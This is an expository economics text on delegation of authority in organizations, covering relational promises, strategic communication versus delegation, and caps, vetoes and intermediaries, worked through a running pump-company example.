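Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that all delegation inside a firm depends on the boss choosing not to overrule her subordinates. She can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top whatever she has promised. They describe delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned", a phrase Alonso and Matouschek (2004) quote in *Relational Delegation*. The subordinate will believe a promise not to overrule him only if the boss would lose more than she would gain by breaking it.

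Suppose managers' initiative is worth $1 million a year to the pump company, and the chief executive would lose it for good if she broke her word. At an interest rate of 10%, keeping that initiative is worth $10 million to her today. She will let a manager build a plant that is $6 million worse for the company than the one she prefers, but she will stop one that is $12 million worse. So he has informal authority only over decisions where following his choice instead of hers costs her less than $10 million.

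Her temptation to break the promise also depends on what she knows. If she cannot judge individual proposals, she considers only their average value and may have no reason to interfere. Better information can make informal delegation harder to sustain, because it shows her which proposals are worst for her. She can make a binding transfer by selling the division, but the manager then runs a separate company.

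In Aghion and Tirole's account, a contract, a company's charter or the law can give a subordinate an irrevocable right to decide. Their example is a board of directors, which has wide powers that shareholders cannot simply take back. A division manager rarely has comparable protection from the chief executive. The opposing argument, that a superior can always take authority back, therefore seems strongest below the board, where most delegation happens.

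*Hands Off! How Organizational Design Can Make Delegation Credible* applies the idea to everyday management. It defines delegation as credible when managers have good reason not to overrule employees or take back their discretion, and everybody knows it. Oticon, a hearing-aid maker, apparently failed to achieve this. In the early 1990s it became famous for its "spaghetti organization", a radical attempt to bring market-like freedom inside a firm. *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* argues that top managers damaged motivation by intervening in decisions they had delegated. This is one interpretation of one company's history, but it shows how the problem can arise even where management has publicly committed to delegation.

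### How much a promise can support

Alonso and Matouschek work out which promises a superior can keep. They return to decisions such as the size of a plant, where the subordinate knows the best size, x, but prefers x + b. The superior stays with the company indefinitely and deals with a new subordinate each time. The subordinate recommends a size, the superior chooses one, and everyone then learns x. The superior can adopt any rule for responding to recommendations, but if she ever breaks it, she and all later subordinates go back to cheap talk.

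In the pump company, b is 10. Suppose that every x from 20 to 100 is equally likely, and that her loss, in millions of dollars, is the square of the distance between the plant's size and x. If the manager trusts her to approve whatever he recommends, he asks for x + 10. She could then subtract 10 to find x and build a plant of size x, avoiding a loss of $100 million. But managers would never trust her again. Their reports would become so vague that she would lose an average of $233 million on each later plant, $133 million more than if she had kept her word.

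Write δ for the weight she puts on the next plant relative to the present one. She keeps her promise if:

100 ≤ 133 × δ/(1 − δ)

This requires δ to be at least 0.43. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is 0.62 if the company builds a plant every five years and 0.39 if it builds one every ten. She can therefore keep the promise in the first case but not in the second.

Even if she can promise to approve everything, she does better to promise approval only up to a certain size, because otherwise she would have to build some plants that are too big for any market. If she puts too little weight on the future to accept plants that are $10 million too large, she can still promise smaller concessions. If managers trust her to accept up to $2 million more than she would like, their reports are as precise as if their bias were $8 million and she had promised nothing.

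Smaller disagreements are also easier to manage through promises. As the disagreement b shrinks, cheap talk becomes more informative, so a superior loses less if she breaks her promise and has to rely on cheap talk afterwards. But her temptation to break the promise shrinks faster, so a promise to approve projects up to a limit becomes credible when b is small enough.

These results weaken the case for giving formal authority away. If the superior can commit herself strongly enough, she does better to keep the right to decide and promise to limit how she uses it. Transferring the right permanently can be her best choice only if her promises have little credibility. The published version, Alonso and Matouschek (2007), retains this result. But the model assumes that every later manager hears about a broken promise and responds to it. A chief executive who expects to leave in three years, or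 whose divisions rarely talk to one another, can credibly promise much less.

Sometimes the subordinate stays while the superiors change. Alonso and Matouschek give the example of British civil servants, who advise one government after another. They observe, without a full analysis, that a sufficiently patient adviser would report the truth to every government, even if the adviser's aims were very different from the government's.

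When the same two people deal with each other for years, the superior can also use future authority as a reward. In the model in Li, Matouschek and Powell's *Power dynamics in organizations* (2017), a subordinate gains more freedom to pursue his own favourite projects later if he recommends ones that are good for the company, and loses freedom if he doesn't. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) explains that these rewards and punishments have to accumulate to keep him motivated, until he has either complete autonomy or none. The superior then has nothing left to offer or threaten. The article's example is the American retailer Sears, whose catalogue division gained power while it was profitable and kept it after the catalogue began to lose a great deal of money. Sears may have had other reasons to keep its catalogue, but in the model a company can reach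 this position by sensibly keeping its promises.

### Reversal at a price

A superior needs less of a reputation if reversing a decision is expensive. Under what Aghion and Tirole call *contingent delegation*, a subordinate can start a project without approval, and his superior can review it later and stop it at a cost. Suppose a manager has begun building a plant that would earn the company nothing, and the chief executive then finds an alternative that would cost $5 million to switch to. She switches if the alternative would earn $10 million, but not if it would earn $2 million. If the manager had needed her approval before starting, she would have overruled him in both cases.

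When a superior can overrule a manager only at a cost, the manager has more reason to investigate than if he needed her prior approval, and less than if she could never overrule him. Her loss of control also falls between those two cases. Similar arrangements exist in politics and finance. A legislature can remove a president only by impeachment, and shareholders may have to go through a takeover or a contested vote to replace a company's managers. Part of the cost of intervening may be a payment to the departing managers rather than a waste of resources.

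### Superiors who want to decide

So far, the superior has wanted to delegate but has had trouble convincing her subordinate that she means it. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) instead considers a superior who keeps too many decisions because she enjoys making them. It cites laboratory experiments in which people gave up money to stay in control.

In their simplest model, the right action depends on local conditions, which vary with variance σ². The subordinate always knows these conditions, but he ignores the effects on other parts of the company, so his choice is b away from the best one. The superior takes these effects into account but knows the local conditions only with probability p. If she decides without knowing them, the company's expected loss is σ². If he decides, it is b². She should therefore delegate when she is uninformed and σ² is greater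 than b². But deciding for herself is worth r to her, so she delegates only if:

σ² ≥ b² + r

Suppose the company loses σ² = 10 when the superior decides uninformed and b² = 4 when the biased subordinate decides, and the superior values keeping the decision at r = 8. When she is uninformed, delegating would save the company 6, but she keeps the decision because she values it at 8. When she is informed, she saves the company 4 by correcting the subordinate's bias. She is therefore worth having only if she is informed at least 60% of the time. If she placed no value on keeping the decision, she would always be worth having, because she would delegate whenever that was better for the company.

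A more biased subordinate can be a reason to remove her. Suppose she is informed half the time and r is still 8. If b² is 1, she delegates when uninformed, so the company benefits from having her. If b² is 4, she keeps decisions she knows nothing about, and the company would do better without her. If b² is 6, she still keeps these decisions, but correcting the subordinate is now valuable enough to outweigh the harm from deciding uninformed. In the usual models of delegation, by contrast, more bias only strengthens the case for central control.

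Hoarding is worst at the top of a hierarchy. Dessein and Holden illustrate this with a university president, a business school dean and the chair of the economics division, who need to hire a professor. The chair knows the candidates but cares mainly about the division, and the dean cares mainly about the school. Suppose σ² = 10, each step down the hierarchy adds a bias of 1, and the dean is informed half the time. An uninformed dean expects a loss of 1 if she delegates to the chair, so she delegates if r is at most 9. If an uninformed president delegates to the dean, the president's loss is 1 when the dean is informed. When the dean is uninformed, the dean passes the decision to the chair, whose bias relative to the president is 2, so the president's loss is 4. The president's average loss from delegating is therefore 2.5, and the president delegates only if r is at most 7.5.

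If r is 8 for both of them, the dean delegates and the president doesn't. The university should then let the business school do its own hiring unless the president is informed at least 75% of the time. So the president may be less biased and better informed than the dean and still be the wrong person to give the decision to. The model assumes that the president can't tell when the dean has passed the decision to the chair, since otherwise he might take it back.

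An owner or a board can respond by removing a layer of management. A top manager who designs the organization will never remove her own position, although she may remove middle managers who hoard decisions. Paying managers to delegate would only partly help, because their taste for power varies. The same payment would be too small for some and would lead others to hand over decisions they should keep.

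## Asking for a report or handing over the decision

The pump company's division manager already knows how much capacity the market can support, so the chief executive doesn't need to give him a reason to find out. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegation therefore doesn't apply here. Dessein's does, and it depends on how much of his knowledge the manager could convey in a report to a chief executive who knows that the manager likes large plants.

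The arithmetic is simpler if plant sizes run from 0 (the $20 million plant) to 1 (the $100 million plant). As in the earlier example, the best size for the company, x, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and the superior's loss is the square of the plant's distance from x. The subordinate's loss is the square of its distance from x + b, where b is the subordinate's bias. The manager's bias of $10 million is 0.125 on this scale, but most of the examples below use 0.1, or $8 million, because it gives rounder numbers.

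### Why full honesty unravels

The superior cannot recover x by subtracting b from the subordinate's figure, because he has a reason to add b more than whatever she subtracts.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, proves that no code that reveals x exactly can last, whether or not it uses numbers. If each value of x had its own message, the superior could work out x from the message and would build a plant of exactly that size. But then a subordinate whose x is 0 would send the message for x = b, and she would build the plant he likes best.

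This proof assumes that the superior always corrects for the subordinate's bias and that he knows she does. Ottaviani also considers a superior who might be naive and take every figure literally. The subordinate then limits his exaggeration, because a naive superior might build a plant larger than even he wants. Ottaviani finds an equilibrium in which he adds b/(1 − p) to the truth, where p is the probability that she is sophisticated enough to correct his figures. With b = 0.1 and p = 0.5, he adds 0.2. A sophisticated superior subtracts 0.2 and learns x exactly, while a naive one builds a plant that is 0.2 too large. In the rest of this section, both parties know that she is sophisticated.

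### The ranges he can report

With b = 0.1, the subordinate can still credibly tell her whether the market is "low" or "high", as long as both understand "low" to mean that x is below 0.3. She then builds a plant whose size is the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If x is exactly 0.3, he would like a plant of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. He prefers 0.15 if x is lower and 0.65 if it is higher. He therefore has no reason to lie, and she has no reason to build anything else. This is an *equilibrium*, meaning each party is doing the best they can given what the other does.

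Drawing the line at 0.5 would not work. She would build 0.25 or 0.75, and a subordinate with x = 0.45 would like 0.55, which is closer to 0.75. He would say "high" when the truth was "low". To prevent this, the "high" range must be wide enough that its middle is too far above the line for him to want to claim it when x is just below the line.

The same reasoning gives the width of every range. Take a boundary at t, with a range of length ℓ below it and a range of length ℓ′ above it. The superior builds t − ℓ/2 or t + ℓ′/2. At the boundary, the subordinate must be indifferent between them, so his favourite size, t + b, must be equally far from both:

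(t + b) − (t − ℓ/2) = (t + ℓ′/2) − (t + b)

This simplifies to:

ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths must add up to 1:

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since ℓ₁ has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so he can report at most two. The first range then has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the second has length 0.7. In general, the largest possible N is (√(1 + 2/b) − 1)/2, rounded up to a whole number. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it is 7 for a bias of 0.01, 4 for 0.04, 3 for 0.08 and 2 for 0.12. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one range is left and it covers the whole scale, so the subordinate can tell her nothing.

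Even a small bias makes reports about large markets very imprecise. With b = 0.01, the shortest of the seven ranges is 0.023 long and the longest is 0.263. On the pump company's scale, the manager wants a plant only $0.8 million bigger than the chief executive does, but when the market is large, his report leaves the chief executive with a range $21 million wide.

The superior may also learn less than this. If she ignores everything the subordinate says, he has no reason to say anything informative, and if he says nothing informative, she is right to ignore him. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it always exists alongside the informative ones. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) counts the possibility of settling into an uninformative equilibrium as a practical risk of asking for reports, whereas delegation has only one equilibrium. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal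 Limited Authority for Principal*, note that the standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria do not eliminate babbling, although one later method selects the most informative equilibrium under certain conditions. The comparisons below assume the most informative equilibrium, which favors reports.

Sobel and Crawford showed that reports take this form in a much wider class of cases. As Kolotilin and colleagues restate the assumptions, each party has a single best decision for every x, and that party's losses grow at an increasing rate as the decision moves away from that best decision. Both parties' best decisions rise with x, and the subordinate's is always higher than the superior's. Almost forty years later, Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a counterexample to some steps of the original proof and supplied a valid proof of the theorem.

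### What each choice costs the superior

When the superior knows only that x lies in a range of length ℓ, she builds the middle of the range, and her average squared miss is ℓ²/12. Since x falls in that range with probability ℓ, the range contributes ℓ³/12 to her expected loss. Adding up all N ranges gives:

Loss with a report = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what she would lose if the N ranges were equally long, and the second is the extra loss because they are not. (Ottaviani's draft prints the first term as 1/(12N), which is a slip.)

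If she delegates, the subordinate builds x + b. The plant is always too big by b, so:

Loss with delegation = b²

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* compares these two options. In this example, if the report is at all informative, N is at least 2, so (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1. The second term of the loss with a report is then at least b², which is the loss from delegation, and the first term adds to it. Delegation is therefore better whenever the subordinate could have told her anything useful.

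With b = 0.1, the range from 0 to 0.3 contributes 0.0023 to her loss and the range from 0.3 to 1 contributes 0.0286, for a total of 0.0308. Her loss under delegation is 0.0100. With no information, she would build a plant of size 0.5 and lose 1/12, or 0.0833. A report removes 63% of this loss from ignorance, and delegation removes 88%.

| Bias, b | Ranges, N | Shortest range | Longest range | Loss with a report | Loss with delegation |
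|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The smaller the subordinate's bias b, the larger the loss with a report is relative to the loss with delegation, although one might expect a report to be good enough when he is nearly loyal. When b is small, the loss with a report is close to b/3, so halving b roughly halves that loss, but it cuts the loss with delegation to a quarter. At b = 0.2, her loss with a report is one and a half times her loss with delegation. At b = 0.01, it is 33 times as large, although both losses are then small.

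### Where delegation stops

The superior's best choice depends on where b falls:

- Below 0.25, the subordinate can send an informative report, but she does better to delegate.
- From 0.25 to about 0.289, his reports are empty, and she still does better to delegate.
- Above about 0.289, she should ignore him and build a plant of 0.5.

The upper cut-off is b = 1/(2√3), where b² equals 1/12. On the pump company's scale, the two cut-offs are $20 million and about $23 million. The manager's bias of $10 million is far below both. In the units of the earlier example, the chief executive loses $100 million on average if she delegates, $233 million if she asks for a report and $533 million if she decides without one.

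In the middle range, she should let the subordinate decide even though she would learn nothing useful from his report. She would use a report to choose the plant she prefers, which gives him a reason to mislead her. When he makes the decision himself, he has no one to mislead, and the plant he builds varies one for one with x.

In this example, she should never ask for a report and then decide. Ottaviani concludes that the example cannot show a real trade-off between asking for a report and delegating the decision. Companies ask for reports all the time, so either they are making a mistake or some of the assumptions do not fit them.

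The subordinate also prefers delegation, partly because he gets the plant he wants. When he reports instead, the superior's plants are the right size for her on average, so his exaggeration gains him nothing, and he also suffers from her imprecision. With b = 0.1, his expected loss is 0.0408, compared with 0.0308 for her. If he could commit to telling the truth, she would build x every time and his loss would fall to 0.0100. He cannot, so the temptation to exaggerate leaves both of them worse off.

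### Why lost information costs more than lost control

A superior who delegates always gets a plant that is too big by the same amount. If she relies on a report, her plant is sometimes too big and sometimes too small. These errors average out to zero, but some are large. With b = 0.1, the report gives her a better plant than delegation would in 40% of cases, when x is close to 0.15 or 0.65. But if x is 1, she builds 0.65 and misses by 0.35, and large misses count heavily because her loss is the square of the miss.

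The squares are not the whole explanation, however. If her loss were simply the distance between the plant and x, the subordinate would still report the same ranges, because at a boundary he only compares two distances. Her average miss would be:

1/(4N) + b²N(N² − 1)/3

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Here that lower bound is b√((N² − 1)/3), which is at least b when N is 2 or more. So even her average miss is at least as large with a report as under delegation. With b = 0.1, it is 0.145 with a report and 0.1 under delegation. A superior has a further reason to delegate if her loss rises more than in proportion to the size of the miss. The result therefore holds for every loss function of this kind, as long as x is uniformly distributed and she minds plants that are too big as much as plants that are too small.

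Her misses are so large because the ranges have to keep widening. A subordinate who wants a bigger plant is always tempted to claim the next range up, and he holds back only because that claim is so vague. Since each range must be 4b longer than the one before, the last ones can be many times as long as the bias. Fewer ranges therefore fit on the scale. With b = 0.01, 43 ranges would fit if all were as short as the first, but the subordinate can report only seven.

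The superior's attitude to risk changes the bias at which she should stop delegating and decide alone. If her loss is proportional to the distance, the cut-off is 0.25, so there is no longer a range in which reports carry no information but delegating is still better than deciding alone. With squared losses, the cut-off is 0.289. If she cared only about the worst possible miss, it would be 0.5, because the plant of 0.5 she would choose alone could be wrong by that much. For the pump company, these cut-offs are $20 million, $23 million and $40 million. The 2000 version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* lists her aversion to risk, congruence and the uncertainty of the environment among the factors that determine how much she gains from delegating.

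### Bias relative to uncertainty

Dessein shows that, in general, a superior should delegate to a better-informed subordinate rather than ask him for a report, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the environment. In the uniform example, only the ratio of the bias to the width of the scale matters, so we can keep the manager's bias at $10 million and vary what the chief executive knows.

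At first she knows only that the best investment lies between $20 million and $100 million, a range of $80 million. Suppose she has built a similar plant before and can narrow this to between $50 million and $80 million. The manager's bias is now a third of the range, so his reports are uninformative. She still loses $100 million on average if she delegates, but only $75 million if she builds a $65 million plant without asking anyone. She should therefore take the decision back, even though the manager is no less informed and no more biased than before, because she needs his knowledge less. With this bias, she should decide alone whenever she can narrow the range to less than about $35 million.

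For a uniform distribution, this cut-off is where the bias equals the standard deviation of x, a measure of how spread out its possible values are. It matches the rule in Dessein and Holden's model, in which a superior with no taste for power delegates when she is uninformed and σ² is greater than b².

Ottaviani summarizes how Dessein extends the theorem beyond the special case of a uniform distribution. Dessein lets x follow more general distributions and lets losses be any convex and symmetric function, which means that they grow at least in proportion to the miss and are the same in both directions. Delegation then beats cheap talk if the bias is small enough, whereas under a uniform distribution it beats every informative report, however large the bias.

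An example shows why the extra condition is necessary. Suppose the best plant size depends mainly on whether a large customer moves to the region. If it does, the best plant costs between $92 million and $100 million, and if it doesn't, between $20 million and $28 million. The two cases are equally likely, as are all the sizes within each range. The manager still wants to spend $10 million more than is best. If he knows the customer isn't coming, the plant he wants costs at most $38 million. Lying would get him one costing $96 million, which is far bigger than he wants. He therefore tells the truth about the customer, and the chief executive builds a plant costing $24 million or $96 million. In the units used before, her average loss is about $5 million, compared with $100 million if she delegates.

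She is more uncertain at the outset than in the uniform case, since the possible sizes are further apart, but here she should ask for a report. The choice depends on how much uncertainty would be left after the manager had told her everything he could credibly say. In this example, a range of only $8 million is left, so she should delegate only if his bias is below about $2.3 million. Whether the bias is small enough to meet Dessein's condition therefore depends on the particular distribution, and delegation can be worse even when the standard deviation is large.

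### Using information and creating it

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior delegates so that the subordinate will go and find out which project is good. If delegating didn't change either party's effort, it could only hurt her. In Dessein's model, nobody makes any effort, but delegation can still help the superior because the company will then use what the subordinate already knows.

The difference comes from whether an uninformed superior can tell how to improve on a proposal. Aghion and Tirole's superior can't tell which other project would suit her better, so the subordinate's recommendation reaches her undistorted and she loses no information by keeping the right to decide. Plant sizes, by contrast, lie on a scale, so if the manager recommends $70 million, the chief executive knows that $60 million would suit her better. Because she can use his recommendation to choose a size he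 likes less, he keeps it vague, and her rough idea of how to improve on his proposals ends up hurting her.

In both models, a superior who delegates gives up a power she would later want to use. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she can no longer overrule the subordinate after she has investigated, and in Dessein's, she can no longer correct his choice after she has seen it. If the manager builds a $70 million plant, the chief executive can infer that the best size was $60 million, and she would change it if she could. Ottaviani describes delegation as a simple and credible way for her to commit to an action she will not like afterwards.

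The two reasons for delegating should apply to different decisions. A sales manager learns what customers want by talking to them every day, whether or not he makes the decisions. This knowledge is soft, so much of it would be lost in a report, and only Dessein's reason supports delegating. Now suppose the manager has to organize a difficult technical survey whose results anyone can check. The chief executive can read the survey herself, and if the manager withheld it, she could assume that it pointed to a small plant. A report would lose no information, so Dessein's reason does not apply. She might still delegate for Aghion and Tirole's reason, because the manager may not bother with the survey if he expects her to overrule him.

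Many decisions involve both kinds of knowledge. Under both models, a company should give decisions to its best-informed managers, so seeing a company do this doesn't show which reason matters. It would help to know whether the managers' information was verifiable and whether they had to put effort into getting it.

### What the result takes for granted

The comparison between reports and delegation relies on several premises, and some are much more realistic than others.

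In the model, the superior knows exactly how biased the subordinate is, and the bias is the same for every x. In a company, she may have only a rough idea of how far the manager's preferred plant exceeds the ideal size. Her estimate matters when she decides whether to delegate, because she bears the full loss of b² once she has given up control. If she thinks the manager's bias is $10 million and it is really $30 million, she expects to lose $100 million but loses $900 million, more than the $533 million she would have lost by deciding alone.

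The subordinate knows x perfectly and the superior knows only its distribution, so delegation wastes none of her knowledge. If she knew something that he didn't, such as the company's plans in another region, she would have to tell him or accept that he would decide without it. Dessein's ranking also depends on the subordinate's perfect knowledge. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, the ranking is reversed if the superior can restrict how precisely he learns x, even though she does not see what he learns.

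The decision can take any value on a scale, but suppose instead that the pump company can buy only one of two standard plants, for $30 million or $80 million. The chief executive prefers the larger one if x is above $55 million, and the manager prefers it if x is above $45 million. He recommends the one he prefers. If he recommends the large plant, x is between $45 million and $100 million, and on average the large plant is the better choice for her. If he recommends the small one, she agrees with him. She follows his advice either way, so a report and delegation lead to the same plant. *Optimally Biased Expertise* likewise notes that a superior may not override an expert over a small disagreement when there are only a few options, but that on a continuous scale any disagreement makes the superior want to change what the expert suggests.

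The argument assumes that the manager's information is soft, meaning he cannot prove it, and that nothing else aligns his interests with hers. If he could prove what x was, or if his pay made him want the same plant as she does, she would lose nothing by asking him for a report. These assumptions hold only partly in most companies, because the accounts show some of what a manager knows and his bonus offsets some of his bias. In that case, b in the formulas is the remaining bias, and x is the part of the market's size that the accounts do not show.

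Finally, the superior can commit to delegating but not to a rule for responding to reports. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025) explain in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* that the model treats decision rights as something a contract can assign, but the subordinate's reports as unverifiable. If the superior could commit to a rule, as Alonso and Matouschek's superior can when she cares enough about her reputation, she would do at least as well by keeping the right to decide as by delegating it.

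Many bosses tell a subordinate to make the decision but expect to see it before it takes effect. According to Kolotilin and colleagues, a subordinate whose decision can be freely changed by his superior is in the same position as one who sends her a message. If the manager knows that the chief executive can reduce his $70 million plant to $60 million, his choice is in effect a report, and he will distort it as he would a report. According to *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, even keeping only the right to reject his choice, without changing it, usually leaves the chief executive worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict between them is extreme.

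## Limits, vetoes and intermediaries

Besides asking the manager for a report or accepting whatever he builds, the pump company's chief executive can let him build any plant up to $90 million, require her approval, put a third person between them or give up some of her own options. On the scale from 0 to 1, with a bias of b = 0.1, her loss is 0.0308 with a report and 0.0100 under full delegation. Another arrangement is therefore useful if it brings her loss below 0.0100, or if it brings her loss below 0.0308 and she can't commit to full delegation.

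### A cap on the subordinate's choice

A *delegation set* is the list or range of actions the subordinate may freely choose from. Under full delegation, the set includes sizes too big for any market, such as the 1.05 he builds when x is 0.95.

Suppose she sets a cap of c. He builds x + b if the cap allows it and c otherwise, so the cap binds when x is above c − b. Her expected loss is:

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

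The first term covers the plants that are too big by b. The second covers the plants at the cap, which range from b too big to 1 − c too small. Raising the cap slightly changes her loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², so the best cap is 1 − b. This gives:

Loss with the best cap = b² − (4/3)b³

When the subordinate builds at the cap of 1 − b, the superior can infer that x is between 1 − 2b and 1. The cap is the middle of that range, so it is also the size she would choose with that information. With b = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9 and her loss is 0.0087. For the pump company, where the manager's bias is $10 million, the best cap is $90 million, which lowers the chief executive's loss from $100 million to $83 million.

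The cap matters more when the bias is large. With b = 0.3, the superior loses 0.090 under full delegation and 0.083 if she decides alone, so she prefers to decide alone. But if she lets the subordinate choose any size up to 0.7, she loses only 0.054. Capped delegation beats deciding alone until b reaches 0.5, which is $40 million for the pump company, while full delegation does so only until the bias reaches about $23 million.

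A cap also protects her if she has misjudged the bias. If the bias is really $30 million, a cap of $90 million reduces her loss from $900 million to $567 million.

Bengt Holmström began the study of delegation sets, and Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that this cap is the best rule that doesn't involve chance. Mylovanov explains in *Veto-Based Delegation* (2004) that gaps in the permitted range make the superior worse off. If she forbids sizes between 0.4 and 0.6, a subordinate who wants a size in that range builds a plant of 0.4 or 0.6, whichever is closer. His plants are still too big by 0.1 on average, but the excess now varies from 0 to 0.2. Her average loss in those cases rises from 0.0100 to 0.0133.

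*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that she cannot gain by using chance to discourage exaggeration. She could do this by agreeing to slightly smaller plants in small markets and making the result of claiming a larger market less predictable. With b = 0.1, her loss from the unpredictability would be at least six times her gain from the smaller plants.

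Gaps can help under other assumptions. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) studies the case where x can take only a few values. Suppose the market can support a plant of exactly $20 million, $60 million or $100 million, each equally likely, and the manager's bias is $24 million. If the chief executive offered him those three sizes, he would choose the $60 million plant in the smallest market, because he would like a $44 million one there. Her best menu contains plants of about $23 million, $65 million and $103 million, which are just far enough apart that he has no reason to pick the next size up. The largest is bigger than any market needs, but it lets her keep the middle one closer to $60 million.

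Anesi and Seidmann mention two other reasons for gaps. Alonso and Matouschek found that a superior may want to exclude middle options if the subordinate's favourite size doesn't change enough with the market. Szalay found that excluding middle options can make a subordinate gather information, since he can no longer fall back on a safe compromise. A superior can also let the subordinate choose his own limits. In *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013), the subordinate knows at the outset how well he will be able to interpret information that arrives later. He first picks one delegation set from a menu, then picks an action from that set after the information arrives.

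### Keeping a veto

Instead of setting a cap, the superior can ask the subordinate to propose a size and keep the right to reject it. If she rejects it, a default takes effect, and her loss depends heavily on that default.

If rejecting the manager's proposal means the pump company builds no plant, the chief executive approves whatever the manager proposes, because building nothing would miss the best size by at least $20 million. The result is the same as under full delegation.

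Now suppose the default is an existing plan for a plant of 0.5, and b = 0.1. The subordinate's proposals lead to the following plants:

| Best size, x | Plant | Superior's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | x + 0.1 | 0.0100 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5, the default | 0.0033 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0433 |
| Above 0.8 | x + 0.1 | 0.0100 |

The superior gains from the veto when x is close to the default, but she loses much more when x is somewhat above it. If she knew that x was 0.65, she would accept a plant of 0.75. But if x were 0.55, the subordinate would also propose 0.75, and the superior would then prefer the default. She therefore can't trust proposals a little above 0.5. She can trust a proposal of 0.9 because the subordinate would prefer the default to a plant that large if x were below 0.6.

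Her expected loss is b² + (16/3)b³, or 0.0153, about 50% more than under full delegation. There are other equilibria. This one assumes that she would accept an unexpected proposal when the only subordinate who could gain by making it is one whose market justifies it.

This is why a veto usually hurts the superior in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. As Mylovanov restates the result for this example, full delegation is better than a veto whenever b is at most a third of the distance from the default to 1. With a default of 0.5, the cut-off is 1/6, or about $13 million for the pump company. Above that cut-off, a superior who is not too averse to risk may do better with a veto. With b = 0.3, for example, in one equilibrium she rejects every proposal above 0.5 and loses 0.069, compared with 0.090 under full delegation.

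Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) reaches the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. In his model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it stops the subordinate from going ahead with low-quality projects and such projects are likely enough. Suppose half of a manager's projects would earn the company $10 million and the other half would lose it $8 million, but he would enjoy running any of them. Under delegation, the average project earns $1 million. If needing approval discourages him from proposing the bad ones, the average rises to $5 million, counting the abandoned projects as zero. Dessein's result seems to apply to decisions about how large something should be, and Marino's to decisions about whether to do it at all.

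Mylovanov shows that a veto can be as good as the best cap if the superior also chooses the default. With b = 0.1, she should set the default at 0.9. She then has no reason to reject a smaller proposal, because the default would be even larger. The subordinate proposes x + 0.1 up to a limit of 0.9, and the superior rejects anything above that. Her loss is 0.0087, the same as with the best cap. A default of 1 would also beat full delegation, with a loss of 0.0093.

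The pump company's chief executive would therefore have to make a $90 million plant the default, to be built unless she approved a smaller one, even though she worries about plants that are too big. The smaller the manager's bias, the larger this default should be. The default must also be her only option after rejecting a proposal. If she could also choose 0.5, she would use it to correct proposals slightly above 0.5, and the manager would start to distort them.

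This arrangement is attractive because she has to specify only one outcome in advance. During the Great Depression, the US Congress developed the legislative veto, which let executive agencies make decisions that Congress could later reject. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983. Justice White argued in his dissent that Congress would now have to either write laws covering endless special circumstances or hand over its lawmaking function.

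However, a veto is not always equivalent to a cap. A veto usually has several equilibria, so the parties may not settle on the one the superior wants. Some outcomes also cannot be achieved if the subordinate wants bigger plants than the superior does in small markets and smaller ones in large markets.

### Giving the decision to a third person

The superior may do better to delegate to an intermediary whose bias lies between hers and the subordinate's. The 2000 version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* describes this as a way to limit the loss of control while preserving enough communication.

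Suppose the manager's bias is 0.3 and the finance director's is 0.15. The manager can't tell the chief executive anything credible, because his bias is above 0.25. But his bias is only 0.15 more than the finance director's, so he can credibly tell the finance director whether x is above or below 0.2. The finance director then builds a plant of size 0.25 or 0.75. The chief executive loses 0.066, less than if she decided alone or delegated to the manager without a cap.

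With b = 0.1, using an intermediary half as biased as the subordinate would give her a loss of 0.0184, nearly twice the loss from full delegation. In the uniform example, an intermediary can do better than full delegation only if b is above 1/6. The pump company's actual manager has a bias of $10 million, which is below this cut-off.

The finance director may also want to pass the decision on. With a bias of 0.15, the finance director would rather let the manager choose any size up to 1 than rely on his report. The chief executive would then lose 0.072. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies this problem for a minister and a senior official, who may delegate to a better-informed junior. If the senior's bias lies between the minister's and the junior's, the minister can do as well as by dealing with the junior directly if he caps what the senior may decide or pass on. This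 doesn't work if the senior is more biased than the junior or biased in the opposite direction.

### A go-between who only gives advice

A third person can help even without the right to decide. Goltsman and colleagues consider a neutral mediator who hears the subordinate's report in private and recommends a size, which the superior is free to ignore. The best mediator adds noise to his recommendation. One who only passed on the subordinate's reports, or left out parts of them, would be useless, because the subordinate could do this himself.

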